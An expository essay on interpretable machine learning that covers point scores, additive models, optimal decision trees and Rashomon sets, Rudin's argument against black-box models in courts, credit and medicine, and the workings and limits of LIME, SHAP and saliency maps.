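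A panel of experts chose the points in CHADS₂. The usual way to get points from data is to run a logistic regression and round the weights. Rounding changes each weight separately, although the regression fits them jointly. Suppose a regression starts from −2 and gives six minor conditions a weight of 0.4 each. A patient with all six has a total of −2 + 2.4 = 0.4, which corresponds to a risk of 60%. Rounding turns every 0.4 into 0, so the same patient's total drops to −2 and the estimated risk to 12%. Multiplying all the weights by 2.5 before rounding would fix this example, but real weights seldom have such a convenient multiplier, and larger points are harder to add up. Ustun and Rudin warn that rounding and scaling can damage *calibration* in ways that are difficult to repair. A model is calibrated if, among the people it gives a 20% risk, about 20% have the predicted outcome.

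Their own method, RiskSLIM, considers only whole-number points from the start. It minimises the usual error measure of logistic regression plus λ times the number of inputs that get any points, and Rudin describes a version that limits the points to between −10 and 10. It might keep one of the six minor conditions at one point and drop the others, or give a point to an input that had a tiny weight in the regression, if that combination predicts better. Finding the best combination is again computationally hard, and according to *FasterRisk* (2022), RiskSLIM's major challenge is the size of the datasets it can handle. The FasterRisk method starts from a good regression with few inputs and unrounded weights, and turns it into a collection of point systems. The problem is also hard to solve by hand, and one of Rudin's medical collaborators spent months adding, removing and rounding variables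 before turning to RiskSLIM.

A readable score can still be bad. Rudin traces scoring systems back to a 1928 parole model that counted being a "recent immigrant" against a prisoner. Courts can also make mistakes in the addition. According to Angelino and colleagues, they have done so in serious criminal cases, using a fully published score with only nine factors. The defendant can at least redo the addition, which Glenn Rodríguez could not do with COMPAS.

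### One curve per input

Points are a crude way to describe something like age. CHADS₂ treats patients of 40 and 74 alike and then adds a point at 75. An additive model replaces the points with a curve for each input:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = β₀ + *f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂) + … + *f*ₙ(*x*ₙ)

Here *p* is the estimated risk, β₀ is a starting value, and each *f* is a curve that the algorithm learns for one input. The left-hand side is the log-odds, which puts the risk on a scale where contributions add up. In ordinary logistic regression, every curve is a straight line. In an additive model, the curve for age can stay flat until 60, climb steeply and then level off, and a reader can see this on a graph. The model need not be sparse and may have dozens of inputs, but a reader can consider them one at a time.

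Simple additive models, however, cannot represent interactions. An additive model that matched the first three rows of the imaginary lender's table would give an applicant with low income and high debt a risk of 0.49, instead of the table's 0.90. Because 0.49 is just under the threshold, the lender would grant the loan. Developers can add a term for income and debt together, which readers can view as a small grid instead of a curve. But 40 inputs form 780 pairs, so the model stays readable only if developers include few of these pairs.

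The best-known argument for models that people can read comes from research on pneumonia. In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat the others at home. A neural network was the most accurate. But a rule-based model trained on the same data had learned that asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying, although doctors know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains that hospitals sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients.

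The pattern was therefore real, and a model that used it would have predicted deaths in those records more accurately. But acting on it would have been dangerous, because a hospital that sent asthmatic patients home as low-risk would have denied them the treatment that had kept such patients alive. The researchers decided not to use the neural network because, although they could have corrected the asthma problem, they had no way to find out what other patterns like this it had learned.

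Caruana and colleagues returned to the pneumonia data with an additive model that included some pairs of inputs. It also wrongly learned that asthma protects patients, but the effect appeared in a separate term that doctors could notice and the researchers could delete or redraw without retraining the rest of the model. Deleting asthma from the data before training would have been less reliable, since the model might have picked up the same pattern from related inputs, such as a patient's medication. Someone who knew about asthma still had to look at the term's graph and spot the mistake, and experiments are needed to test whether people do this reliably.

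### Similar cases in images

Curves and points are of little use for photographs, because each input is the brightness of a single pixel. Rudin describes how Chen, Li and colleagues instead add a "prototype layer" to the end of a neural network. During training, the layer picks out parts of the training images as typical of a class, such as the head of one species of bird or the feathers of another. Given a new photograph, the network measures how closely parts of it resemble each prototype and adds up the weighted similarities. It might label a bird a clay-coloured sparrow because its head, throat and feathers resemble those of clay-coloured sparrows in the training set. Rudin reports that such networks have so far been roughly as accurate as the ones they were built from.

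The prototypes and similarity scores are part of the calculation that produces the label, so unlike a post-hoc explanation, they cannot differ from what the network computed. But the network also learns how to measure similarity, and that earlier step is as hard to read as any other neural network. A birdwatcher can see that the network matched two throats, but not whether it matched their colour, texture or the blur of the background.

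### From one good tree to all of them

For decades, most software built decision trees greedily, choosing the question that best separated the cases at each step and never revisiting earlier choices. This is fast but can miss obvious patterns. Suppose borrowers default when their answers to two questions differ. Neither answer alone separates good borrowers from bad ones, so neither question would score well as a greedy method's first choice. *Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second* (Babbar, McTavish and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier comparisons in which the best possible trees beat greedy ones by one or two percentage points on average, and by as much as ten on some datasets.

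The SPLIT algorithm builds decision trees by searching thoroughly near the top of the tree and greedily near the leaves, where a poor choice affects fewer cases. On bicycle rental data, it took about 10 seconds, compared with about 1,000 for an exact method, and its trees were nearly as good.

Other recent work computes a whole *Rashomon set*, meaning all the models of a given class that predict a dataset almost as well as the best one. Rudin argues that large Rashomon sets probably contain readable models. A lender with the whole set could also choose a tree that avoids a suspect input, or one that its loan officers find clearest, without first expressing those preferences as a formula. The size of these sets is an obstacle, since ten inputs and four levels of questions can yield more than a trillion good trees, according to Arslan, van der Linden and colleagues (2025) in *SORTeD Rashomon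 Sets of Sparse Decision Trees*. Their method produces the trees from best to worst, so the user can stop at any point and still have the best ones. It is up to a hundred times faster than its predecessor.

Heile, McTavish and colleagues (2026), in *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS*, gained far more speed by accepting a few omissions. For every question that might come next, their algorithm quickly finds a decent way to finish the tree, and it drops the question if the finished tree makes too many errors. In rare cases a better way to finish existed, and the algorithm misses a good tree. On every dataset where the researchers could check against the complete set, it found more than 98% of the trees on average. On one dataset with 472 yes-or-no inputs, it finished in 35 seconds, while the method of Arslan and colleagues took more than 34 hours. *Largest Rashomon sets of decision trees for robust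 contextual optimization*, from October 2026, works with a compact representation of the set instead of listing the trees.

These results weaken the old argument that good readable models take too long to compute, at least for tabular data and trees a few levels deep. They also give the model's builder more discretion, since two readable trees with almost the same error rate can treat Ben differently.

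### Hard cases

A decision tree with 4,096 leaves looks like a black box when viewed as a whole, but if it is evenly balanced, each applicant passes through only twelve questions, and a loan officer could read those out. Rudin discusses a similar model that refuses a loan if any one of several hundred combinations of conditions applies, for example a recent late payment together with a high share of late payments overall. The lender needs to show a refused applicant only one combination that applies. That is a true and sufficient reason for the refusal, and it gives the applicant something specific to contest. It is less useful for planning, because an applicant who fixes that problem may still match another combination. An auditor looking for discrimination would have to examine all the combinations.

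People can be able to follow each decision a tree makes without being able to understand the whole tree. Babbar and colleagues cite studies in which people found trees with fewer leaves easier to understand. In one of these studies, people also preferred deep trees to shallow ones with the same number of leaves, so readability depends on more than size.

The opposite problem arises with a very short rule such as "refuse if factor 12 is above 0.4", where factor 12 is a number that a neural network extracts from an applicant's bank transactions. Anyone can apply this rule, even though nobody can say what it means. It passes every test of sparsity, but the network that produces factor 12 is still a black box. Angelino and colleagues say that CORELS is not designed for problems with uninterpretable inputs, though it could combine the outputs of separate classifiers for different parts of an image.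 That would help only if people could tell what each classifier detects. Human judgements can cause the same problem. Rodríguez could not have learned from any published formula what the prison employee meant by "notable disciplinary issues".

COMPAS remains a hard case because its owner has not published it. Rudin concludes from its documentation that it would be an interpretable model if the owner did. The company's own staff may well be able to follow how it reaches a score, but Rodríguez and the parole board could not. Restricting a model's form makes it possible for people to read it, but the owner still has to let them. If a lender or court buys a simple model under a secrecy agreement, the people it judges won't be able to read it.

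## Rudin's case for replacing black boxes in high-stakes decisions

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has made the best-known case for using readable models instead of black boxes with explanations attached. Rudin's paper, which appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2019, makes four main claims about high-stakes decisions:

1. A readable model can usually predict as well as a black box.
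2. A post-hoc explanation of a black box is wrong in some cases, and the people who receive it cannot tell which.
3. Officials cannot sensibly combine an opaque score with facts that the model lacks.
4. Complicated models need many inputs, and people make mistakes when they enter them.

If all four claims are true, an organisation that chooses a black box gives up understanding without gaining accuracy. Most of the dispute is about the claim of equal accuracy. If the black box predicts better, the organisation has to weigh false explanations, awkward scores and data-entry mistakes against better predictions, which in medicine can save lives.

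### Courts, credit and manholes

Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and readability must conflict. She is writing mainly about structured data, meaning tables whose columns represent recognisable things, such as income or the number of prior offences. She criticises a 2016 chart from DARPA, the US defence research agency, that shows accuracy falling smoothly as models become easier to explain. The chart's axes have no numbers, and it isn't based on data. Guidotti and colleagues, who build readable models themselves, do describe a trade-off. They write that users today often have to choose between readable models with limited performance and black boxes.

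Rudin's main example is COMPAS. On the Broward County records, COMPAS and the three-rule CORELS list have similar rates of correct predictions and false alarms. COMPAS needs an expensive licence and more than 130 pieces of information, while the rule list is free and needs only a person's age, sex and number of prior offences.

This is weaker evidence about complexity than it looks. According to Rudin, experts designed COMPAS without machine learning, and it is a black box only because it is secret. The comparison therefore suggests that courts gain no accuracy by using a secret model, but it cannot show how accurate a truly complicated model would be. On that question, Rudin cites other studies in which standard machine-learning methods and readable ones predicted reoffending about equally well, under several definitions and for several types of crime. The rule list also had a local advantage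 because it learned from Broward County's own records. And similar accuracy can mean that neither method predicts very well.

A credit-scoring competition that FICO ran in 2018 provides a more direct test. FICO asked entrants to build a black box to predict default and then explain it. Rudin's team "did not follow the rules", in the words of We Count's *Why Are We Using Black Box Models in AI*, and instead submitted a readable additive model, which won a prize from FICO. Rudin reports that black boxes did no better than readable models on the competition's data.

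She had reached the same view through an earlier project in New York. Starting in 2007, her team tried to predict which of the city's manholes would catch fire or explode, using inspection reports, dispatchers' typed notes and cable records from the nineteenth century. On any fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance. But the power company's engineers could read the simpler models and point out what looked wrong, so the team corrected the data and dropped false assumptions. This improved the predictions significantly, and by the end the most accurate models were sparse. Rudin told Quanta Magazine (2023) that she didn't know at the time that this was interpretable machine learning.

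This evidence suggests that readability can increase accuracy, because people can fix the problems they see. But it comes from only one team, and no second team cleaned up the same data using a black box and explanation tools, so we don't know how much of the improvement depended on readable models.

### Why a simple model may exist

In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman observed that many different models often fit the same data about equally well, which he called the Rashomon effect. He also thought that accurate models generally had to be complex. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, argues that the Rashomon effect undermines this view.

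Her argument starts from noise, which here means that people with identical records can have different outcomes. Suppose 100 borrowers match on every input and 20 default. No model can do better than giving each a 20% risk, so a network with a million parameters cannot improve on a one-line rule that does the same. Noise also leads flexible models to fit chance patterns in the training data, so their builders have to limit complexity to predict new cases well. Within those limits, a larger share of the possible models perform about equally well.

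The last step is that simple functions can often approximate complicated ones. For example, a smooth curve may stay close to a wigglier one along its whole length. If the Rashomon set contains every curve close to the wiggly one, it contains the smooth curve too.

A large Rashomon set does not guarantee this, because every model in it could be complicated. For instance, thousands of complicated models might fit the imaginary lender's table, while no additive model could fit it without a term for income and debt together. Rudin therefore includes the condition that the simpler class can represent the complicated models well enough. Her theory is a reason to search for a readable model, and the fast algorithms for decision trees have greatly reduced the computing time that search takes.

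Rudin thinks Breiman saw a trade-off because he compared black boxes with linear models and greedily built decision trees, leaving out additive models and optimised trees. One of his critics, Bruce Hoadley, had already found that more flexible readable models could compete with black boxes. Hoadley, who designed credit scores at Fair Isaac (now FICO), reported that models with 27 to 36 inputs all performed the same. His readable scorecard slightly outperformed a colleague's neural network with 2,000 weights. Breiman replied that this was an exception.

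### What larger benchmarks show

*TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) tested the question more broadly. It compared 16 kinds of model on 51 datasets that represent real prediction tasks, selected from 1,053. The models included linear models and the Explainable Boosting Machine, an additive model that also includes some pairs of inputs, like the one Caruana and colleagues used for pneumonia.

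For yes-or-no outcomes, they measured each model's AUC. For a credit model, this is the chance that a randomly chosen borrower who defaulted has a higher risk score than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. A score of 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin. Their results include these:

| Prediction | Linear model | Additive model | Best model tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default on home-equity credit (FICO's data) | 0.786 | 0.799 | 0.801 |
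| Default on a credit card | 0.745 | 0.784 | 0.788 |
| Bankruptcy of Polish companies | 0.891 | 0.964 | 0.981 |
| Whether a driver accepts a coupon | 0.735 | 0.807 | 0.852 |

On FICO's data, the additive model ranks 799 of every 1,000 pairs correctly and the best black box ranks 801. A lender could hardly justify using an unreadable model by that difference. The linear model ranks 786 correctly, so a lender that treated it as the only readable option would think that choosing a readable model sacrifices about seven times as much accuracy. Erickson and colleagues averaged several versions of each model to get these scores, so even the additive model's score comes from something more complicated than a single set of curves.

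The coupon result is harder for Rudin to explain. The data come from a survey she and her colleagues used in a paper on readable rules. People's willingness to accept a coupon is surely noisy, yet the best black box ranks 45 more pairs per 1,000 correctly than the additive model.

Gaps in accuracy are larger for physical measurements, which fits Rudin's theory because these data contain less random noise. In predicting how much sound an aircraft wing section makes, the additive model's typical error was 1.9 decibels, compared with 1.1 for the best model.

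Overall rankings can hide these differences in size. Erickson and colleagues rank models by Elo rating, which counts a win by 0.002 on credit data as much as a large win on wing noise. The additive model's rating of 1292 against the leader's 1569 implies that the leader would win about five comparisons in six.

Tabular foundation models have since raised the standard for black boxes. The best known is TabPFN, whose second version Hollmann and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2025. Its developers pretrain it on huge numbers of artificial tables. A user gives it records of past cases and a new case, and it makes a prediction without further training. Erickson and colleagues found that it outperformed other models on small datasets.

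Prior Labs, the company behind TabPFN, reported in September 2026 that a newer version ranked first on the whole benchmark. According to *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), the strongest variant beat the best competitor that was not a foundation model in 96% of tests. Similar models, such as TabFM and EXAONE-Tabular, also rank near the top. The report's leaderboard tables include no additive or linear models, although *Explaining Tabular Foundation Model Differences Through Meta-Features* (2026) lists both among the methods TabArena evaluates.

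The bankruptcy data illustrate why progress in black boxes matters for Rudin's argument. The best model of 2025 scored 0.981, and Prior Labs now describes the problem as almost perfectly solved, with scores above 0.997. The additive model ranked 36 of every 1,000 pairs wrongly, while the newest models rank fewer than 3 wrongly. Rudin wrote that complex networks had made no dent in many noisy problems "because they can't". She may be right about problems that are noisy, but errors by today's models do not prove that a problem is noisy, because better models may find a pattern in what had been taken for chance.

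These benchmark results may not carry over to practice. TabArena splits records at random, while a lender has to predict how future borrowers will behave. A separate benchmark tests models on data from later periods, or on groups missing from the training data, such as patients at a new hospital. Prior Labs found that carefully tuned conventional neural networks still beat TabPFN-3.5 on those tests and on very large datasets. Which model performs best can therefore depend on the test. The result does not favour readable models, though, because those networks are also black boxes.

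Rudin accepts that complex neural networks dominate for images and text. She attributes this to the lack of noise, since a photograph of a chair always shows a chair, and a more complex model can therefore be more accurate. This explanation doesn't cover every medical image. A scan may not show whether a patient's cancer will return, so the outcome is noisy, but a rule list still can't do much with individual pixels. Rudin's argument that interpretable models can be as accurate as black boxes needs both a noisy outcome and inputs that mean something to people.

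Opacity is still a problem in these tasks. Rudin describes a network for reading chest X-rays that had learned to use the word "portable" on the image. The word indicated the type of X-ray machine used and gave no direct information about the patient's lungs, so the network could easily do worse at a hospital with different equipment.

### Explanations that are wrong somewhere

Rudin mostly uses "explanation" to mean a second model that imitates the black box. If the imitation gave the same output in every case, a lender could use it instead of the black box. So if the lender still needs the black box, the imitation must differ from it somewhere. An imitation that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong about it the other 10%. Rudin concludes that people cannot trust the explanations, and therefore cannot trust the black box either.

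The errors may also be concentrated among the people who most need an explanation. If a lender's model refuses one applicant in ten, the rule "always lend" agrees with the model 90% of the time but explains none of the refusals.

Rudin's best-known example concerns COMPAS, which the news organisation ProPublica accused of racial bias in 2016. Part of ProPublica's evidence was a linear model of COMPAS scores in which race still made a difference after controlling for age and criminal history. Rudin objects that COMPAS does not seem to be linear, and that ProPublica's model could have used race even if COMPAS did not.

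For example, suppose a score depends only on age, with 9 points at age 20, 4 at 40 and 3 at 60. Half the people in one group are 20 and half are 60, while everyone in another group is 40. A straight line through the first group's scores gives 6 points at age 40, but everyone in the second group has 4. A linear model that includes group membership would therefore subtract two points for belonging to the second group, even though the real score does not depend on group.

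Rudin cannot prove that this happened, because COMPAS is secret. ProPublica also found that, among defendants who were not charged again, COMPAS had rated black defendants as higher risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Rudin's objection does not affect this finding, which is a count of outcomes and holds whichever inputs COMPAS uses.

The philosopher Will Fleisher, in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (2022), argues that an explanation can be inexact. Scientists often learn from models they know to be false. The ideal gas law treats molecules as points that don't attract one another, but it helps people understand how pressure, volume and temperature relate. Fleisher thinks a simplified account of a black box can help in the same way, by leaving out details that don't matter to the question being asked.

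This is a good reply to the claim that any inaccuracy makes an explanation worthless. But a chemist knows roughly when the gas law fails, for example at very high pressure, while an applicant told "refuse if income is low" does not know when that rule fails. Simplification works better for a developer who wants to understand general tendencies and can test where the simple account fails.

Rudin's argument also does not apply to every kind of explanation. "Birthplace is not an input" and "your score would have been 0.30 with normal debt" can both be completely true of a model without reproducing it, and the lender can check the second by running the model again. Rudin objects to relying on statements like the second for other reasons, including that the easiest change to make differs from person to person.

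### Facts outside the data

According to Rudin, COMPAS scores do not account for how serious the current crime is. Judges are supposed to weigh that alongside the score themselves, but she suspects that many don't know this. Those who think the score already covers the seriousness of the crime may give the crime too little weight, and even those who know it doesn't must guess how much to adjust a score whose formula is secret.

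A published list of inputs would solve part of this problem, because the judge could see that the crime is not on it. Decision-makers can also combine outside evidence with an opaque score if the score is a well-calibrated probability. Suppose a borrower's risk of default is 0.20, or odds of 1 to 4. If the loan officer learns something that halves the odds, they become 1 to 8, and the risk falls to about 0.11.

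But this calculation goes wrong if the model already accounts for part of the new information. An applicant's upcoming pay rise may result from a promotion, and the model may already use job title. An officer who can read the model can see how much weight job title has, while one with only a list of inputs would know about the overlap but not its size. Even a readable model wouldn't show how much the pay rise itself should count, so the officer would still have to guess that.

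### One mistake in 130 answers

Rudin says that typing errors seem to be common in COMPAS assessments and sometimes change decisions. She asks what would happen if people got 1% of the entries wrong. If mistakes were independent, about 73% of forms with 130 entries would contain at least one, compared with about 3% of forms for a rule list with three inputs.

The 1% is an assumption, and real mistakes probably cluster, since a careless employee may get many entries wrong on the same form. The overall error rate could be 1% even if 90% of the forms had no mistakes. The chance of a mistake also depends on how many answers a score uses. Eric Loomis's report listed 21 questions and answers, which would give a 19% chance of at least one mistake.

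A longer form can also make each mistake matter less. One wrong answer among 130 may barely change a score, while a wrong age could easily reverse the prediction of a three-rule list. But as Glenn Rodríguez's case showed, nobody can assume a mistake is harmless without seeing the weights.

Strictly speaking, this is an argument against having many inputs rather than against opacity, since a black box can use three inputs and a readable additive model can use fifty. Opacity makes mistakes harder to find and their effects harder to estimate, but a shorter form would reduce the number of mistakes whether or not anyone could read the model.

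### Who profits from a black box

Rudin blames the business model for courts and hospitals buying complicated models when simple ones work so well. A company can charge for every prediction from a secret model, but it could hardly charge for three rules that a clerk can copy onto a card. The company also doesn't pay for most of its mistakes. A wrong entry in the data may keep someone in prison for extra years, but the company that sold the score loses nothing. Rudin compares these companies to the rating agencies that misjudged mortgage investments before the 2008 financial crisis.

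Another of her examples is BreezoMeter, a company whose air-quality estimates Google displayed during the California wildfires of 2018. BreezoMeter rated the air good while other models rated it dangerous and people were finding ash on their cars. Outsiders could not find out what had gone wrong. The US Environmental Protection Agency already had a free, well-tested index.

A lender that builds its own model has different incentives. It loses money when borrowers default, so it has good reason to care about accuracy. But when it turns away someone who would have repaid, it seldom finds out, and it may lose much less than that person does.

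The stronger of Rudin's two policy proposals would ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions whenever a readable model performs equally well. Companies that sold a black box anyway could be held responsible, much as they are for false advertising. To replace the income from secret models, a government or foundation could pay developers a lump sum for a readable model and release it to the public. Rudin admits that an overly broad ban could discourage companies from working on useful applications.

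A ban would need a definition of "equally well". On FICO's data, a regulator would have to decide whether a difference of 0.002 in AUC is enough to permit a black box. Someone would also have to look for a readable model that does as well, and outsiders can't do that if only the vendor has the data. Researchers could challenge COMPAS because they had the Broward County records.

Rudin's weaker proposal would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate readable methods are on the same task. They could still use one, but they would have to try the alternatives and show buyers how much accuracy, if any, the black box adds. An organisation could cheat by comparing a carefully tuned black box with a badly built readable model, though Rudin expects fear of criticism to discourage this. A firmer rule would name the methods to be tested, including at least an additive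 model and an optimised tree, and let an independent tester run them on data that the vendor has not seen.

### The opaque surgeon

Supporters of black boxes sometimes offer a choice between a human surgeon who can explain every step but loses 15 patients in 100, and a robot surgeon that nobody understands but that loses only 2. It seems foolish to choose the human for the sake of an explanation. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard note that several writers on medical AI have recently suggested that explainable systems are likely to be less accurate.

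In their 2019 article about the FICO competition, Rudin and the historian Joanna Radin replied that the example takes for granted the trade-off it is supposed to prove. The only choices are an accurate black box and an inaccurate human, with no option of a robot that is just as accurate and can explain its decisions. They also point out that a patient with a clotting disorder would need some way to tell the robot about it. The death rates mean little unless we know which patients they come from.

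This is a convincing reply to people who use the example to defend black boxes in general. But a patient who needs an operation tomorrow and has only these two surgeons to choose from should probably choose the robot, if the two death rates come from similar patients. Rudin also can't assume that the better robot exists, because a surgical robot has to interpret images, and she accepts that complex networks have the advantage there.

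Surgery is also a poor comparison for parole, because a hospital can count deaths after operations, but a parole board cannot learn whether the prisoners it refused would have reoffended. Prisoners also have no choice about the score, unlike a patient who chooses the robot and accepts the risk.

### Where the argument holds

Rudin's case is strongest when the records have meaningful columns and the outcome depends partly on chance, as with loan defaults, rearrests and many hospital risks. In credit scoring, a good additive model performs almost as well as the best black box, so a lender would need some other reason to prefer the black box. The coupon and bankruptcy results are a reason to measure the performance gap in each case before deciding. If the gap is large, someone has to decide how many extra mistakes to accept for a readable model, and the people harmed by those mistakes may not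 be the ones who need the explanation.

The case is weaker for physical measurements, and weakest for images, sound and free text, where a fully readable model can seldom compete with a black box. Rudin herself told AIhub, a website about AI research, that black boxes are generally fine when mistakes don't matter much, as in advertising, or when a person can check or correct the output afterwards. Breast screening only partly meets the second condition, because a biopsy cannot reveal a cancer that everyone missed.

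Many decisions involve more than one kind of data. A lender might receive photographs of payslips along with an application form. It could use a neural network to read the income from each photograph, let the applicant correct the figure, and then use a readable model to decide on the loan.

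## Explanations that score each input

A lender that keeps its black box can still attach an explanation to every refusal, usually a *feature attribution*. This gives each input (or "feature") a share of the credit or blame for one output. For the imaginary lender's refused applicant, it might be "low income +0.45, high debt +0.35". An attribution only summarises one of the model's outputs, whereas the similar-looking points in a medical scoring system are part of the model itself, which a doctor runs by adding them up. Different attribution methods summarise the same output differently.

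### LIME: a simple model of one neighbourhood

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. They reasoned that a model too complicated to describe as a whole may still behave simply around a single case. LIME needs no access to the model's parameters, only the ability to run it on new inputs. It works in four steps:

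1. Make many altered copies of the case by switching some of its features off. For a text this means deleting words, and for a photograph it means greying out patches.
2. Run the black box on every copy.
3. Give each copy a weight, so that copies close to the original count for more.
4. Fit a linear model to the results, using only a few features. Its coefficients are the explanation.

In symbols, LIME looks for the linear model *g* with the lowest value of

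Σ π(*z*) × (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*))²

where *f* is the black box, *z* runs over the copies and π(*z*) is the weight of each copy. The weight shrinks with distance from the original, at a rate that the user sets.

The loan model has only two features, so LIME uses four versions of the applicant, including the original. Switching off "low income" means giving the applicant a normal income. Suppose a copy with one change counts half as much as the original, and the copy with both changes counts a quarter as much. The best-fitting linear model then gives low income a coefficient of 0.53 and high debt 0.43. It estimates the applicant's risk as 0.84 instead of 0.90, and the risk for someone with normal income and normal debt as −0.12, which is impossible. The fit allows that error because such a person is far from the applicant and so counts least.

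The coefficients depend heavily on the weights, even when the model and the applicant stay the same. If all four versions count equally, low income gets 0.45 and high debt 0.35. If distant versions count for almost nothing, these rise towards 0.70 and 0.60, which is how far the risk would fall if the applicant changed only income or only debt. Lundberg and Lee (2017) point out in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* that LIME sets its weights by rule of thumb.

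With more features, LIME has to draw a random sample of copies, so two runs on the same case can give different scores. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) argues that users should not overlook the uncertainty in fitting these explanations.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on models they could read directly, trained to tell positive from negative reviews of books and DVDs using at most ten words for any one review. LIME found more than 90% of the words these models relied on, but models this simple can be understood without it. They also describe two ways the method can fail. A model may be so irregular, even near the input being explained, that no linear model describes it faithfully. And some behaviour doesn't correspond to any feature that LIME can switch off. If a network labels sepia photographs "retro", greying out one patch at a time will not reveal why, because the colour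 is everywhere. LIME can measure how well its linear model fits the copies, so software could warn users when the fit is poor.

### SHAP: dividing up the distance from a baseline

Lundberg and Lee proposed SHAP, a method with firmer foundations. It uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. The inputs are the members, and the winnings are the difference between the model's output for this case and a baseline output. SHAP adds the inputs one at a time, records how much each one changes the output, and averages each input's changes over every possible order.

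For the loan, take an applicant with normal income and normal debt as the baseline, with a risk of 0.10.

| Order | Low income adds | High debt adds |
|---|---|---|
| Income first, then debt | 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20 | 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60 |
| Debt first, then income | 0.90 − 0.20 = 0.70 | 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.10 |
| Average | 0.45 | 0.35 |

The two scores add up to 0.80, which is 0.90 minus 0.10. SHAP has evenly split the 0.50 that comes from the combination of low income and high debt, giving 0.25 to each. A reader who sees only 0.45 and 0.35 cannot tell that the combination contributed to both scores.

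For a model with *d* inputs, the score of input *j* is

φⱼ = Σ [ |*J*|! (*d* − |*J*| − 1)! / *d*! ] × [ *v*(*J* with *j*) − *v*(*J*) ]

The sum runs over every set *J* of the other inputs, and |*J*| is the number of inputs in the set. *v*(*J*) is the model's average output when only the inputs in *J* have the applicant's values. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in *J* come before *j*. This share is always one half when there are two inputs. With 20 inputs, each score requires more than half a million sets, so software usually estimates the scores. Lundberg and Lee showed that a LIME-style regression produces Shapley values if it weights the copies in a particular way.

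They also proved that Shapley values are the only additive scores with three properties. The scores and the baseline add up to the model's output. A missing feature scores nothing. And if a model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other inputs are, its score does not fall. LIME's usual settings can violate the first and third of these. But the proof assumes that somebody has already decided what a "missing" feature is, and this decision can change the scores completely:

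| The applicant compared with | Baseline risk | Low income | High debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone with normal income and normal debt | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| A pool in which 90% have low income and 20% have high debt | 0.39 | 0.05 | 0.46 |
| Someone with low income and normal debt | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.60 |

(The middle row assumes that income and debt are unrelated in the pool.) Every row is a correct Shapley calculation for the same applicant and model. This applicant's low income is nearly typical in a poor area, so debt gets nearly all the blame there. A lender that would rather not discuss income could choose a baseline that gives income a small score, and an applicant who receives scores without the baseline cannot interpret them.

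When inputs are correlated, a feature that the model does not use can also receive a score. Lundberg and Lee define the effect of a missing feature by averaging over people who share the features already known. Suppose again that the applicants in one district are exactly those with both low income and high debt, and that the four kinds of applicant are equally common. Anyone who knows that an applicant lives there then knows that the risk is 0.90. The calculation gives the district 0.28, low income 0.13 and high debt 0.11, although the model does not use addresses.

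Most software avoids this by treating the inputs as independent, which gives the district a score of zero. But the software then has to run the model on people who do not exist, such as a resident of that district with a normal income, and the model's output for these imaginary people affects the scores for real ones. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) examines an extreme case, a class of models with two inputs that are always equal in real data. It proves that SHAP scores for these models reveal nothing about the model's predictions for real cases beyond the one already known.

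A dishonest developer can exploit the artificial cases. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2019), Slack, Hilgard and colleagues built biased models that treated these cases differently from real ones, so the explanations made the models look unbiased. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence, but Günther and colleagues list further successful manipulations and cite a 2024 result that checking explanations after the fact is hard. An auditor who suspects this would do better to run the model on real applicants' records and compare the outcomes.

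### Saliency maps

In a photograph the inputs are pixels, and the attribution becomes a picture. A *saliency map* highlights the pixels that matter most to the network's score for a given label. The simplest version, which *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) applied to image classifiers, uses the gradient

∂*S* / ∂*x*ᵢ

where *S* is the score for a label such as "husky" and *x*ᵢ is the brightness of pixel *i*. If the gradient is 3, brightening that pixel by 0.01 raises the score by about 0.03.

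Gradients describe only the effect of tiny changes in the input. Suppose a loan model checks whether debt is above 10,000. For an applicant who owes 25,000, one unit more or less makes no difference, so the gradient is zero, even though the debt may have caused the refusal. Researchers have devised many variants to deal with this problem and with the speckled look of raw gradient maps. One multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a baseline image, often a black one, to the photograph. Guided Backpropagation drops negative gradients as they pass back through the network, and Grad-CAM produces a coarse heat map from one of the network's last layers.

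Rudin uses a photograph of a dog to show what such maps leave out. The maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same. A map can show which region affects a label but not how the network uses that region. She adds that demonstrations of these methods tend to show only the map for the correct label, which would hide this problem even if the network were always wrong.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested this worry with two experiments. If a map explains what a network has learned, it should change when that learning is destroyed. In the first experiment, they replaced the weights of trained networks with random numbers, layer by layer from the output end. In the second, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained new networks on them. These networks memorised more than 95% of the wrong labels but did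 no better than chance on new images.

The gradient map and Grad-CAM changed substantially in both experiments. Guided Backpropagation and a variant called Guided Grad-CAM showed no change even when every weight was random. Integrated Gradients fell in between: after several layers were randomised, a viewer could still make out the photographed bird in its map, although the pattern of positive and negative scores was unrelated to the original. The bird remained visible partly because the method multiplies gradients by the input. A black background pixel has a value of zero and scores zero whatever the network does, so a white digit on black stands out even if the network has learned nothing.

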